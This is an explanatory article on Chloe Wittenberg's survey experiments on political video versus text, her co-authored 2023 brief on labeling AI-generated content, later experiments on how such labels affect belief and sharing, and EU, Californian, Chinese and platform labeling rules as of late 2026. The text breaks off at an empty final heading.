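# Chloe Wittenberg's research on labels for AI-generated content and on political persuasion

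## Wittenberg's background and her experiments on video and text

Chloe Wittenberg is a political scientist who studies what leads people to believe political messages and be persuaded by them. Most of her work uses experiments in online surveys of Americans, and nearly all of it is co-authored. Her most frequent co-authors are Adam Berinsky, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and David Rand, who was a professor of management and cognitive science there when they worked together. She and her co-authors have compared political video with text, written a 2023 policy brief on labels for AI-generated content, tested such labels, and measured what campaigns gain by matching ads to their audience.

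Wittenberg studied political science and psychology at Swarthmore College, where she wrote a thesis on how people form opinions about conflicts abroad. She then spent three years as a research analyst at the Center for Effective Philanthropy. In 2017 she began a PhD at MIT, in the Political Experiments Research Lab directed by Berinsky. Her topic came from the alarm over deepfakes, synthetic videos that pass for real footage. She told Zimmerman (2023), in the department profile *Analyzing pathways to persuasion*, that people worried about deepfakes assumed video had a special power over attitudes, and she wanted to know whether it did. She received her PhD in 2023 and stayed at MIT as a postdoctoral researcher.

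By the time the label experiments were published in May 2025, Wittenberg was working for Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) disclose in *Labeling AI-generated media online* that she took the job after carrying out the research. They also disclose that Google had previously funded research by Rand and Berinsky, and that Meta had funded research by Rand. Meta labels AI-generated posts, so it has a stake in what such research finds. The job can hardly have shaped the data: the surveys ran in October and December 2023, the team had registered its hypotheses and analysis plans beforehand, MIT grants paid for the work, and anyone can download the results. Wittenberg could in principle have moved to Meta while the team was still writing or revising the paper, which the journal received only in September 2024.

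### How a survey experiment works

A survey experiment randomly assigns respondents to see different material and then compares their answers. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a short ad for free college tuition changes opinions. She recruits 2,000 people, and a computer randomly assigns each person, with equal odds, to watch the ad or to watch nothing. Everyone then rates the statement "public college tuition should be free" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Because only chance decided who saw the ad, the two groups should be nearly alike in age, party and everything else. The gap between their average ratings, called the treatment effect, therefore comes from the ad or from chance, which matters less as the groups grow.

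Researchers often express the gap in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely the answers are spread. If one SD in the tuition example is 1.2 points on the five-point scale, an effect of 0.1 SD is 0.12 points, about the same as 12 people in every 100 moving up one point while the rest don't change. An effect of 0.3 SD is about the same as 36 people in 100 moving up one point. If the answers follow a bell curve, the smaller effect would move a person in the middle of the comparison group to about the 54th percentile, and the larger would move them to about the 62nd. A shift of 0.1 SD would be hard to notice in one person, but it might be worth paying for in a campaign that reaches millions of voters.

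### Why corrections fall short

Before the video experiments came out, Wittenberg and her adviser, Berinsky, wrote *Misinformation and Its Correction* (2020), a review chapter on why false beliefs persist after they are corrected. They used "misinformation" as an umbrella term for falsehoods, whether or not they were spread deliberately, because it is very hard to establish whether the person who spreads a falsehood believes it.

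The best-supported answer is the continued influence effect, in which people go on reasoning from a false claim even when they remember that it was retracted. The standard experiment uses a story about a warehouse fire. Readers learn that volatile chemicals in a closet caused the fire, and later that the closet was empty, yet many still mention the chemicals when they explain what happened. One explanation is that people build a mental model of the event, and the retraction leaves that model without a cause, so they keep the old cause until they get a new one. In many studies, though not all, corrections work better when they supply an alternative cause, which fits this explanation. Another explanation is that the false claim comes to mind automatically, while recalling the retraction takes effort. Wittenberg and Berinsky doubted that the warehouse design suits politics, because the same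 source usually gives both the claim and the correction, and because the invented stories don't involve party loyalties.

Party loyalty leads to motivated reasoning, in which people process information so as to reach a conclusion they already want. They find evidence that suits them more credible and think up counterarguments to the rest. Political knowledge can make this worse. Berinsky had found that politically engaged people reject rumors more often than others do, but that well-informed Republicans were more likely to accept rumors about Democrats. In 2010 Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that some people who read a correction that contradicted their politics became more attached to the false belief. Researchers came to call this the worldview backfire effect.

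Later attempts to find this effect mostly failed. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested a wide range of divisive issues, partly using Nyhan and Reifler's own wording, and found little sign of it. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock found none on gun control or capital punishment. Wittenberg and Berinsky still left the question open in 2020, noting that most experiments measured beliefs only minutes after the correction and that a backfire might take longer to appear. They also pointed out that the answer depends on the comparison. A correction that repeats a rumor may leave people with more accurate beliefs than the rumor alone would, but less accurate ones than if they had heard neither.

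A second worry was that a correction that repeats a falsehood makes it more familiar and so more believable. In one study, people who had read a flyer on myths and facts about the flu vaccine could tell the two apart at first, but after a short break they mistook myths for facts more often than facts for myths. But Ullrich Ecker and colleagues found that retractions worked better when they reminded people of the original claim, perhaps because readers could then see that the claim and the retraction conflicted.

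Later research on warning labels has provided evidence against a general backfire effect. By 2025 Wittenberg and colleagues could cite work by Cameron Martel and Rand showing that fact-checkers' warnings are effective even for people who distrust fact-checkers, the group in which one would expect a backfire if the effect were common. Corrections do have other limits. Their effects can fade. In Berinsky's study of the rumor that health reform would create "death panels", people who had read a correction were no more likely to reject the rumor a week later than people who had not. Corrections also seem to do little to change people's views of politicians or policies, even when they make people's factual beliefs more accurate.

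### Video against transcript

Wittenberg's best-known experiment was based on the difference between accepting a fact and changing an attitude. *The (Minimal) Persuasive Advantage of Political Video over Text*, a 2020 working paper by Wittenberg, Berinsky and colleagues, had already distinguished believability from persuasion, which the�phrase "seeing is believing" conflates. Believability is how far people think that a depicted event happened, or that a speaker said what the message shows. Persuasion is a change in attitudes or intended behavior. A person may be certain that Senator Bernie Sanders called for free public college and still oppose it, or doubt that he said it and still come to favor the idea more.

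Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021), in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, tested the two separately in two survey experiments with 7,609 Americans and 72 clips. Study 1, in March and April 2021, used 48 professionally made political ads on topics such as climate change, healthcare and the minimum wage. Study 2, in May 2021, used 24 widely viewed YouTube clips about COVID-19, some political and others as simple as a handwashing demonstration. For each of three or four messages, a computer randomly assigned the respondent to watch the video, read a transcript or go straight to the questions without seeing either.

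After watching a video or reading a transcript, respondents rated how sure they were that the event had really happened (in the Sanders example, that he "actually said" tuition should be free). All respondents, including those who saw neither, rated their agreement with the message's main claim. The results below are in standard deviations (SD), and the brackets show the range that contains the true effect with 95% probability, given the data and the statistical model.

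| Outcome | Study 1: political ads | Study 2: COVID-19 clips |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the event happened, video vs. transcript | 0.26 [0.23, 0.30] | 0.28 [0.23, 0.33] |
| Agreement with the claim, video vs. transcript | 0.08 [0.05, 0.11] | 0.11 [0.07, 0.16] |
| Intention to share, video vs. transcript | 0.08 [0.05, 0.10] | 0.08 [0.03, 0.12] |
| Interest in learning more, video vs. transcript | 0.01 [−0.01, 0.04] | 0.01 [−0.03, 0.05] |
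| Perceived importance of the topic, video vs. transcript | 0.04 [0.01, 0.07] | not asked |
| Agreement with the claim, transcript vs. nothing | 0.07 [0.04, 0.11] | 0.14 [0.08, 0.20] |

Video made people noticeably more confident that an event had happened but only slightly more likely to agree with the message. The largest effect on attitudes for any of the 72 messages was smaller than the smallest effect on belief. The statistical model pulls each clip's estimate somewhat toward the average, which makes this gap look a little clearer than it would in the raw answers. The team found no consistent differences by age, party, political knowledge or how much people enjoy careful reasoning.

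Whether video's advantage is "minimal" depends on the comparison. The 0.08 SD effect on attitudes is tiny next to the effect on belief, partly because people have settled views on the minimum wage and hardly any view on whether a senator spoke a particular sentence. Almost any message should change the belief more easily than the attitude. The last row of the table gives a fairer comparison. In the ads study, a transcript moved attitudes by 0.07 SD and video added another 0.08, so video had roughly twice the effect of its own transcript. In the COVID-19 study, video added somewhat less than the transcript had achieved by itself. Wittenberg and colleagues similarly conclude that as much as half of video's persuasive effect comes from something other than the information in it. They could not tell whether the faces, the voices or the music were responsible.

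They could make this division only because the transcripts reproduced every spoken word and described the important visual cues. With the information held constant, any remaining difference comes from the medium. If the team had compared an ad with a newspaper column on the same issue, the two would also have differed in their arguments and examples, and the team couldn't have told which difference caused the result. But using transcripts makes the comparison less realistic. Campaigns don't hand out transcripts, and a well-made column is probably more persuasive than a transcript, so the study may well overstate video's advantage over the political writing that people read.

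### Attention and time

The design also had an opposite effect, because respondents gave the videos and transcripts more attention than someone scrolling on a phone would. They could not choose what came next, and before taking part they had to answer questions proving that they had watched and listened to a test clip. Of the 7,982 people who consented to Study 1, only 4,629 passed, which left a group able and willing to sit through video.

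This matters because a message can't persuade people who skip it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 10 of every 100 users stop to read a text post and 20 stop to watch the video version. With the effects from the ads study, the text would move the average opinion of all 100 by 0.007 SD and the video by 0.03 SD. Video would have about four times the total effect, although it has only twice the effect on each person who pays attention. Wittenberg and colleagues raised the possibility and called for experiments on the platforms.

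Wittenberg compared political video and text in her dissertation, which draws on eight survey experiments with more than 20,000 adults and a large set of political posts that appeared on Facebook over five years. In the Facebook data, Wittenberg (2023) found that political videos tended to attract more interest and attention than text-based news articles. But when people in a controlled experiment chose what political media to consume and share, they showed no consistent preference for video. These findings are compatible because videos and articles on Facebook may differ in who posts them, what topics they cover, and how the platform ranks them. The experiment removes those differences, but it also removes much of the context of a real feed. The Facebook data are therefore consistent with video having a large advantage in reach, but they do not show that people prefer video for the format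 itself.

The dissertation also tested whether the effects last, since the 2021 study measured attitudes only right after each message. In a two-part experiment with over 2,000 Americans, Wittenberg asked for opinions immediately and again several days later. She told Zimmerman that video and text both changed opinions, that both effects wore off slightly, and that there was virtually no difference between them at either point. A sample of that size might not detect a gap as small as 0.08 SD, so the result does not contradict the earlier one. It is evidence against the idea that video has a much larger effect that appears only later. Some of the persuasion lasted several days, while the benefit of the "death panels" correction had gone within a week, but the experiments differ in too many ways for a direct comparison.

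### From genuine clips to deepfakes

Deepfakes had prompted the research, and at the end of the 2021 paper Wittenberg and colleagues suggested that worries about the unparalleled persuasiveness of video misinformation "may be somewhat premature". They inferred this from experiments with clips that were all authentic as far as they knew, and they told respondents so afterwards. They called for new experiments with deepfakes and with "cheap fakes", which deceive through simple editing. Discussing the study, Wittenberg told MIT News that researchers still knew "surprisingly little" about how people process political video compared with text.

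The inference could fail if fabricated video is more or less believable than genuine video. The 2025 label paper by Wittenberg and colleagues cites newer experimental work on this by Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger, also published in 2025. Its title summarizes the result: "Political deepfakes are as credible as other fake media and (sometimes) real media". The finding supports the 2021 remark in that deepfakes were no more credible than other fakes. It is not otherwise reassuring, because a fake that people sometimes find as credible as real footage can do harm even if it is no more credible than a fake headline. The finding also concerns credibility rather than persuasion, and the 2021 study showed that the two need to be measured separately.

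The other weak point is the kind of message. The clips in Study 1 argued for policies, and whether Sanders really said that college should be free has little bearing on whether it should be. A deepfake is more likely to show a candidate taking a bribe or insulting voters. Anyone who believes that happened has a reason to think worse of the candidate, so a gain in believability could change attitudes much more than it did for ads about the minimum wage. An experiment on this would have to show the same invented scandal as video and as text, then ask people whether it happened and what they now think of the politician.

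It should also repeat its questions after telling people that the scandal was invented. In the 2020 chapter, Wittenberg and Berinsky describe "belief echoes", the political scientist Emily Thorson's term for the way a false charge can keep affecting people's attitudes after they accept that it is false. This can happen because the bad feeling returns automatically or because people reason that there must have been some basis for the charge. If the same is true of fabricated video, a viewer who learns that the footage is fake may stop believing in the event but still like the politician less.

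## The 2023 policy brief on labeling AI-generated content

If people still think less of a politician after learning that a video was fake, it makes sense to warn them while they watch. Labels on AI-generated content could do this, and by late 2023 they had support from politicians and technology companies. A bipartisan bill in the US Senate would have made AI developers disclose when content came from their systems, and seven leading companies had made a similar pledge at the White House. In response, Wittenberg wrote a policy brief, *Labeling AI-Generated Content* (2023), with Berinsky, Rand and Ziv Epstein, then a research assistant at the MIT Media Lab. The brief, which MIT published on November 28, discusses what such labels should achieve. It covers images, audio and video but not text.

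The brief is a conceptual analysis with no new experiment. Because little direct evidence on AI labels existed, the team relied on research about fact-checking labels, which make people less likely to believe and share false posts. That research may not fully apply to AI labels, because a fact-checking label marks a claim as false, while "AI-generated" identifies only where the content came from. The older studies are therefore a better guide to labels that warn of deception than to labels that describe how content was made.

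### Two goals for a label

The brief's main claim is that whoever runs a labeling program must first choose its goal. One goal is to tell viewers how the content was made or edited, whatever its effects, as a process-based label such as "AI-generated" does. Another, which the brief calls "impact-based", is to keep content from misleading people, whatever tools its creator used. In their 2025 paper, Wittenberg and colleagues use the term "harm-based" for labels that warn that content may mislead.

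The brief sorts examples by whether AI produced them and whether they could mislead, to show that the goals differ. The table below takes one example of each combination and adds the label it would get under each kind of program.

| Example | AI-generated? | Misleading? | Process-based label? | Harm-based label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A synthetic video of an event that never happened | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
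| Real footage that someone spliced to present it out of context | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| A family photo from which an AI tool removed strangers in the background | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A photo whose brightness and contrast someone adjusted in an editing app | No | No | No | No |

A process-based program would put the same label on the family photo as on the invented event, and it would not label the spliced footage. A viewer who used its labels to spot deception would wrongly suspect the photo and trust the spliced footage. A harm-based program would label both deceptive videos, but someone has to judge what is misleading, and that depends on how people use the content. The family photo, for example, would mislead if a hotel used it to advertise an empty beach.

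Wittenberg and colleagues give three reasons why one might still prefer process-based labels. Openness about where content comes from may be valuable in itself. Platforms may also find it easier and less contentious to establish how a video was made than whether it is true. And people who distrust fact-checkers may accept a label that seems neutral. The last reason now looks weaker, since Martel and Rand found that fact-checkers' warnings work on these people too. The second depends on how well platforms can identify AI content, a task the brief describes as difficult.

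A label's goal also affects its tone and how the platform ranks the post. A process-based label should be neutral because much AI-generated content is harmless, and for the same reason it should probably not affect the post's ranking. A harm-based label should sound negative because it is meant to make people less likely to believe and share the post, and the platform should perhaps also show the post to fewer people.

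### Which words people understand

The brief's discussion of label wording draws on a survey by Epstein, Rand, Cathy Fang and Antonio Arechar, which Wittenberg did not work on. Eastwood's *How should AI-generated content be labeled?* reports that they surveyed more than 5,100 people in the United States, Mexico, Brazil, India and China, in four languages. Each participant received one of nine terms at random, read descriptions of 20 types of content, and judged whether the term applied to each.

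Respondents most consistently linked "AI generated", "generated with an AI tool" and "AI manipulated" to content made with AI, whether or not it was misleading. They linked "deepfake" and "manipulated" to misleading content, whether or not it was made with AI. "Edited", "synthetic" and "not real" fitted neither category well. Adding "AI" to "manipulated" changed how people understood the word, perhaps because it made them think mostly about the technology. A platform that uses "AI manipulated" to warn of deception will probably lead viewers to think only about the tools.

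Respondents in China took "artificial" to mean "made by a human", nearly the opposite of a label's intended meaning, but only when the word appeared without "intelligence". Rand told Eastwood that labels therefore need testing in different countries.

The survey shows what people think the terms mean, but not whether they would notice a label in a feed or believe a post less because of it. Respondents said that both kinds of label would make them less confident that the depicted events had happened. If they predicted their own reactions correctly, even a neutrally worded process-based label would lower belief in accurate content made with AI. Two early experiments on news headlines suggested the same.

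### How to find the content

A platform can ask creators to declare their use of AI. Many early programs relied on this approach, which takes few resources and little enforcement. But the people most likely to do harm with AI are the least likely to declare that they used it.

Detection software looks for statistical patterns that AI systems leave in images or sound, so it doesn't need the creator's cooperation. But it can miss content from new systems or content designed to evade it, and it gives only a probability. In a hypothetical case, 1% of a million posts are AI-generated, and a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the authentic posts. It would label 9,000 posts correctly and 9,900 wrongly. If 20% of the posts were AI-generated, only about 4% of the labels would be wrong, but the detector would miss 20,000 AI-generated posts. Wittenberg and colleagues warn that errors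 in either direction could reduce people's trust in the labels and in media generally.

The brief presents signed provenance records as more promising. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. A camera or AI tool attaches a record of how it produced the file and signs it cryptographically. Editing programs can add signed entries, and anyone can later check whether the record is intact. Because the record can start when the content is created, nobody has to guess afterwards how the content was made. The system works only if many companies adopt a common standard, and the brief suggests that governments could require them to. Even then, a screenshot usually doesn't carry the record, and an accurate record doesn't stop someone from adding a false caption.

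Some companies therefore also use watermarks, which are signals hidden in the image or sound itself. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) describes Google's work on C2PA and on its own watermark, SynthID, and names OpenAI and Nvidia as partners. Such cooperation addresses the adoption problem, but people who run a downloadable model on their own computers can often leave the marks out.

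### Predicted side effects

Wittenberg and colleagues also suggest that labels could change how people judge unlabeled content. Frequent reminders that AI can fabricate video might lead people to doubt genuine footage. Labels might also cause an "implied authenticity effect", in which people trust unlabeled content more because other content is labeled. This would resemble the "implied truth effect" that Gordon Pennycook, Rand and colleagues reported in 2020, in which warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe false headlines without warnings.

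Some extra trust in unlabeled images would be reasonable. Suppose that 30 of every 100 images are AI-generated and the platform labels 24 of them. Only 6 of the 76 unlabeled images are then AI-generated, or about 8%, compared with 30% of all images. But if the platform relies on creators to declare their use of AI, those 6 probably include most of the images made to deceive, and viewers would trust them more too. General distrust and implied authenticity would move belief in unlabeled content in opposite directions, so only experiments can show which effect is stronger.

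Two further predictions are about long-term effects. Users may stop noticing labels, as they learned to ignore banner ads, or labels may make AI-generated content appear so common that posting it seems normal.

### Rules and platform practice in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act combines the two goals. It requires providers of AI systems to mark the text, images, audio and video that their systems generate in a machine-readable format, with exceptions such as minor editing. It also requires people and organizations that use AI professionally (deployers) to visibly label deepfakes and AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. These duties have applied since August 2, 2026. An amendment adopted that year gave providers of systems already on the market until December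 2 to add the machine-readable marks. That grace period has ended (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Violations can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The machine-readable marks serve the process goal. The visible labels combine that goal with a concern about misleading content, because the Act counts an AI-generated or manipulated image, recording or video as a deepfake only if it resembles something real and people could wrongly take it for genuine or true. The potential to mislead helps determine which content needs a label, but the label only has to tell viewers that AI was involved.

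*What constitutes a Deep Fake? (2024)* criticized this definition as too vague and asked whether it covered ordinary photo features such as Google's "best take". The European Commission offered some answers in July 2026 in its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems*. The guidelines count a synthetic avatar of a chief executive congratulating employees as a deepfake, because the deployer need not intend to deceive anyone. They also list removing a passerby as an edit that may be too minor to create a deepfake, depending on the context.

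Of the four examples in the table, only the synthetic video would clearly need a visible label, and only if its maker was using AI professionally. The spliced footage falls outside the rule because it was made without AI. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, partly fills this gap. It lists prominent markings on deceptive images, audio and video, however they were made, among the steps that very large platforms may take to reduce systemic risks (European Commission, 2026).

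EU officials have used both goals to justify the rules. When the Commission published a voluntary code of practice on marking and labeling in June 2026, its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen said that Europeans have "a right to know" whether AI made or altered what they see, according to a press release reprinted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *European Commission published the final Code of Practice on marking and labelling* (2026). The Commission's own notice, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), mentions a lower risk of deception and manipulation. The code offers deployers an optional EU icon, which could prevent the confusion that Wittenberg and colleagues expected from many different types of label. About 190 organizations, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, have signed the code, according to CADE's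 *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*.

California's AI Transparency Act is closer to a purely process-based rule. The 2024 law requires providers of AI systems with more than a million monthly users to embed hidden provenance information in images, video and audio and to offer a free tool that detects it. Providers must also offer users an optional visible label. In 2025 the legislature delayed the law's start from January 1 to August 2, 2026, and required large platforms to show users any available provenance information starting in 2027. Until 2027 the law does little against deception, because someone who wants to mislead people won't choose the visible label.

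China's labeling measures took effect on September 1, 2025. They require hidden labels in the metadata of AI-generated files and visible labels on kinds of output that could confuse the public. Platforms must also check uploads. They label a post as AI-generated if its metadata identify it as such, as possibly AI-generated if only the uploader declares it, and as suspected if they find only other traces of AI. This system uses all three identification methods in the brief and shows viewers how strong the evidence is. The labels describe only how the content was made, although whether a label must be visible depends partly on whether the content could deceive people.

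Meta's experience shows how hard it is to decide how much AI use warrants a label. *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Reinisch, 2026) dates the company's approach to February 2024. Tech Policy Press' *Lawmakers push for AI labels* reports that Meta revised its "Made with AI" label after complaints that it appeared on photos with only minor edits. The new wording, "AI info", is vaguer but still process-based. Meta also said in 2024 that it might use a more prominent label when altered content posed a particularly high risk of deceiving the public on an important matter, which is closer to the impact goal. Elav Horwitz of the advertising company McCann Worldgroup asked in Digiday whether emails would need a label too, now that Gmail helps to write them.

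TikTok has required creators to label realistic AI-generated content since 2023. Like the EU, it considers the potential to mislead when choosing what to label, but its labels describe only how the content was made. In July 2026 it announced wider use of detection, an in-app guide to AI content and a seat on C2PA's steering committee (The News International, *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling*, 2026).

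### The objection to singling out AI

Lisinska and Castro (2024) argue in *Why AI-Generated Content Labeling Mandates Fall Short* that mandatory labels for AI content are neither reasonable nor effective. They say that most AI output is harmless and that policymakers should build trust in online content as a whole instead of singling out one technology.

Wittenberg and colleagues had accepted much of this a year earlier. Their table of four combinations includes harmless AI content and deceptive content made without AI, and they note that concern about misinformation usually motivates calls for AI labels. Rand asked Eastwood whether the concern was "really about AI-generated content per se" or about misleading content. In the brief, Wittenberg and colleagues still allow that information about origin may have value of its own, and they see regulation as a way to get companies to adopt shared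 provenance standards. They do not conclude that mandates are a mistake. Fisher (2024) goes further in *Something AI Should Tell You*, concluding that public platforms should enforce a duty to label synthetic content.

The objection is convincing against a process-based mandate meant only to prevent deception, since such a mandate would label the family photo and miss the spliced footage. It is weaker against provenance records, which can also help people confirm that a photo is authentic. California's 2025 amendment supports this use by requiring that, from 2028, makers of new cameras and phones sold in the state let users embed provenance information in the pictures they take.

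## Experiments on how people respond to AI labels

When the 2023 brief appeared, its authors had already run the first of two experiments on the kinds of labels it discussed. They worked on both with Gabrielle Péloquin-Skulski, also of MIT. The team tested labels on misleading fake images, where labels should be most useful. Other researchers have since tested them on accurate posts, on written arguments, on a real platform, and in feeds where only some AI images are labeled.

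### Misleading images

Each respondent saw a screenshot of one social media post with an image that journalists or fact-checkers had found to be both AI-generated and misleading, such as a picture implying that Joe Biden had converted to Buddhism. Respondents first said how likely they were to share, like or comment on the post, or to look for more information. They then answered unrelated questions, meant to distract them from the post and its label, before rating how much they believed the post's claim.

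Experiment 1, run in October 2023 with 3,223 Americans and 14 posts, compared unlabeled posts with posts carrying one of four labels: "AI-Generated", "Artificial" (edited or digitally altered), "Manipulated" (altered, manipulated or fabricated) and "False" (reviewed by independent fact-checkers). Experiment 2, run in December with 4,356 other Americans and 29 posts, tested labels made from two parts. One part described the process and read either "generated using artificial intelligence" or "edited or digitally altered". The other warned that the image "could mislead people". Respondents saw one part alone, a hybrid label with both, or no label.

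The table gives the effects in SD, compared with the same posts without a label.

| Outcome | Any label, Experiment 1 | Any label, Experiment 2 | "AI-Generated" alone, Experiment 1 | "AI-Generated" alone, Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the claim | −0.21 [−0.29, −0.12] | −0.25 [−0.33, −0.17] | −0.14 [−0.24, −0.03] | about −0.23 |
| Credibility of the image | not asked | −0.34 [−0.42, −0.26] | not asked | about −0.33 |
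| Intention to share | −0.15 [−0.24, −0.07] | −0.11 [−0.20, −0.03] | −0.04 [−0.15, 0.08] | −0.07 [−0.18, 0.04] |
| Intention to like | −0.17 [−0.26, −0.08] | −0.09 [−0.17, −0.001] | −0.02 [−0.14, 0.09] | −0.03 [−0.14, 0.07] |
| Intention to comment | −0.07 [−0.16, 0.02] | −0.03 [−0.11, 0.06] | 0.03 [−0.08, 0.15] | 0.03 [−0.08, 0.13] |
| Interest in learning more | −0.11 [−0.19, −0.02] | −0.08 [−0.17, −0.003] | −0.03 [−0.14, 0.08] | −0.02 [−0.12, 0.08] |

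Every label lowered belief. In Experiment 1, "Manipulated" lowered it by 0.27 SD and "False" by 0.23 SD, but only "Manipulated" had a clearly larger effect than "AI-Generated". The hybrid labels in Experiment 2 lowered belief the most, by 0.34 SD with "generated using artificial intelligence" and 0.28 SD with "edited or digitally altered".

It is easy to misread how the two parts of a hybrid combine. Wittenberg and colleagues report an effect of 0.18 SD for the AI cue and 0.14 for the "could mislead" cue. These add up to 0.32, so the hybrid's 0.34 looks slightly better than the sum of its parts. But each figure is an average over labels with and without the other cue, which means that the hybrid is already in both. Working back from the averages and the reported interaction gives about 0.23 SD for the AI cue alone (the figure in the table) and about 0.21 for the warning alone. If the two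 simply added up, the hybrid would have lowered belief by 0.44 SD. The shortfall of 0.10 SD could be due to chance, but nothing suggests that the cues reinforce each other. For the credibility of the image they clearly overlap: the hybrid's effect was 0.38 SD, not much more than the AI cue achieved alone. (The published text drops the minus sign from a few estimates, but their intervals show that they are negative.)

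The plain "AI-Generated" label lowered belief but had little effect on intended sharing. The difference can't be due to the label's effect fading, because respondents answered the sharing question first. People also share posts because they are funny or relevant to their own lives, whether or not they believe them. The intervals still include a drop in sharing of 0.15 SD or slightly more, so the results don't show that the label had no effect on sharing.

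Respondents also rated the labels, and found "AI-Generated" more informative than "False" or "Misleading" about how the image was made. In Experiment 2 they also rated it 0.21 SD more helpful than "Misleading" for judging whether the content was true, although the label doesn't indicate whether content is true. They apparently inferred that content made with AI was probably false, which was correct for these images.

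Every respondent in these experiments saw a post, whereas the earlier video study had a group that saw nothing, so the results can't show how much of a fake image's influence the labels removed. For ethical reasons, the team also left out images containing serious allegations of personal misconduct, so the experiments did not test labels on a fabricated scandal about a candidate, where they might matter most.

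### Accurate posts

A platform that labels everything made with AI will also label accurate posts. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found that people rated news headlines labeled as AI-generated as less accurate, and were less willing to share them, even when the headlines were true. Respondents assumed that AI had produced the whole story. Kim, Lee and Park pooled 31 studies of news and found that labels naming AI, rather than a person, as the source slightly reduced credibility. The reduction was larger for articles that a person had actually written. Journalists would face this larger loss if a detector wrongly flagged their work as AI-generated.

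*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two survey experiments in which 11,044 respondents evaluated political news posts. Labels made AI-generated images seem less authentic, as intended, but they also lowered belief in the posts and willingness to share them when the claims were true.

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, looked more closely at how people use the labels. Their 1,354 participants from the United States and the EU each judged 24 posts, six for each combination of true or false claim and AI-generated or human-made image. One group saw no labels, one saw a correct label on every AI image, and one saw labels that were wrong for a third of the posts. The team considered whether labels make people more careful about all posts, make them more careful about labeled posts only, or lead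 them to assume without thinking that a labeled post's claim is false.

The results fit the third possibility. Participants rejected false claims with AI images 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it didn't. But participants in the groups that saw labels were less likely to believe true claims with AI images and more likely to believe false claims with human-made photos.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues also measured how well people could tell true claims from false ones, using a score called sensitivity, or *d′*. The formula is *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *H* is the share of true claims a person accepts, *F* is the share of false claims they accept, and *z* converts each share into a position on a bell curve. Someone who accepts true and false claims equally often scores zero. The average was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. Given how cautious these participants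 were, that is about the same as accepting one fewer true claim and one more false claim in every hundred of each. The difference is tiny and only just larger than chance would easily produce, but people did worse with the labels, which are meant to help them judge what is true.

Some of the lost belief in true claims is reasonable. A synthetic picture isn't evidence that something happened, so a reader who learns that a story's picture is synthetic has one less reason to believe it. The test was also somewhat artificial. The team found too few true claims with AI images, so it made some by rewriting the captions of false posts. Most news organizations also don't yet illustrate stories with realistic AI images.

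Suspicion of AI can also hurt outlets that publish authentic photos. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either a news agency's photo or a matching AI image. Many who saw the real photo thought it was AI-generated. Participants who thought their image was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the outlet's newsletter, even if the photo was real. Labels did little to correct these mistakes. The researchers assigned the images but not what people believed about them, so part of that gap may come from people who already distrusted the outlet.

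### Posts without a label

The brief predicted an implied authenticity effect, in which labeling some content leads people to place extra trust in unlabeled content. This effect matters more when many fakes go unlabeled. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) audited Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube after the EU's labeling duties took effect. They collected 10,722 posts on sensitive topics and had experts examine 500 of them. The platforms had labeled only 33% of the deepfakes the experts identified. When the team uploaded AI-generated files that carried standard provenance signals, the platforms labeled 61% of them and commonly stripped the signals afterwards.

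In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested the prediction directly. In April 2025 they showed 877 German Instagram users six authentic photos and six AI-generated or AI-altered images, in random order. Two groups saw labels on three of the six AI images, and a third group saw no labels. Participants then judged whether each event had really happened.

The "AI-generated" label lowered belief in the images that carried it by 0.27 SD, and the "Misleading" label by 0.28 SD. These similar effects don't show that process-based and harm-based labels work equally well, because the text under "Misleading" also told people that AI had generated the image, making it what Wittenberg and colleagues would call a hybrid label. The effect of the "AI-generated" label was at least as large as in their 2023 experiments, so there is no sign that growing familiarity with AI had weakened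 it by 2025. But the participants were mostly young Germans who answered in one sitting of about ten minutes, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people respond after months of scrolling past such labels.

Images without a label gained 0.057 SD in perceived authenticity, about a fifth of the direct effect. The gain was larger for authentic photos than for unlabeled AI images, but the sample was too small to establish a difference, and the gain for the AI images could have been chance. Extra trust in authentic photos could still mislead people, because Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that participants became more likely to believe false claims next to real photos. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found that partial labeling made unlabeled content seem more authentic. Altay and Gilardi found no such spillover for headlines. For images,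 then, the available tests support implied authenticity over the general distrust that the brief also listed as a concern.

A rough calculation combines the German estimates with the audit. Of 100 deepfakes, platforms label 33. On a scale from 0 to 1, a label lowers belief in each of those by about 0.09, or 3.0 in total. Belief in each of the other 67 rises by 0.01 to 0.02, or about 0.7 to 1.3 in total. Labels still reduce belief in deepfakes overall, but this spillover cancels between a quarter and two fifths of the reduction. At the upper estimate of the spillover, labeling fewer than about 17 of the 100 would increase average belief in deepfakes. This assumes that the spillover stays as large as in the experiment, where half of the AI images had labels. It would probably shrink if people rarely saw labels.

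### Engagement on real platforms

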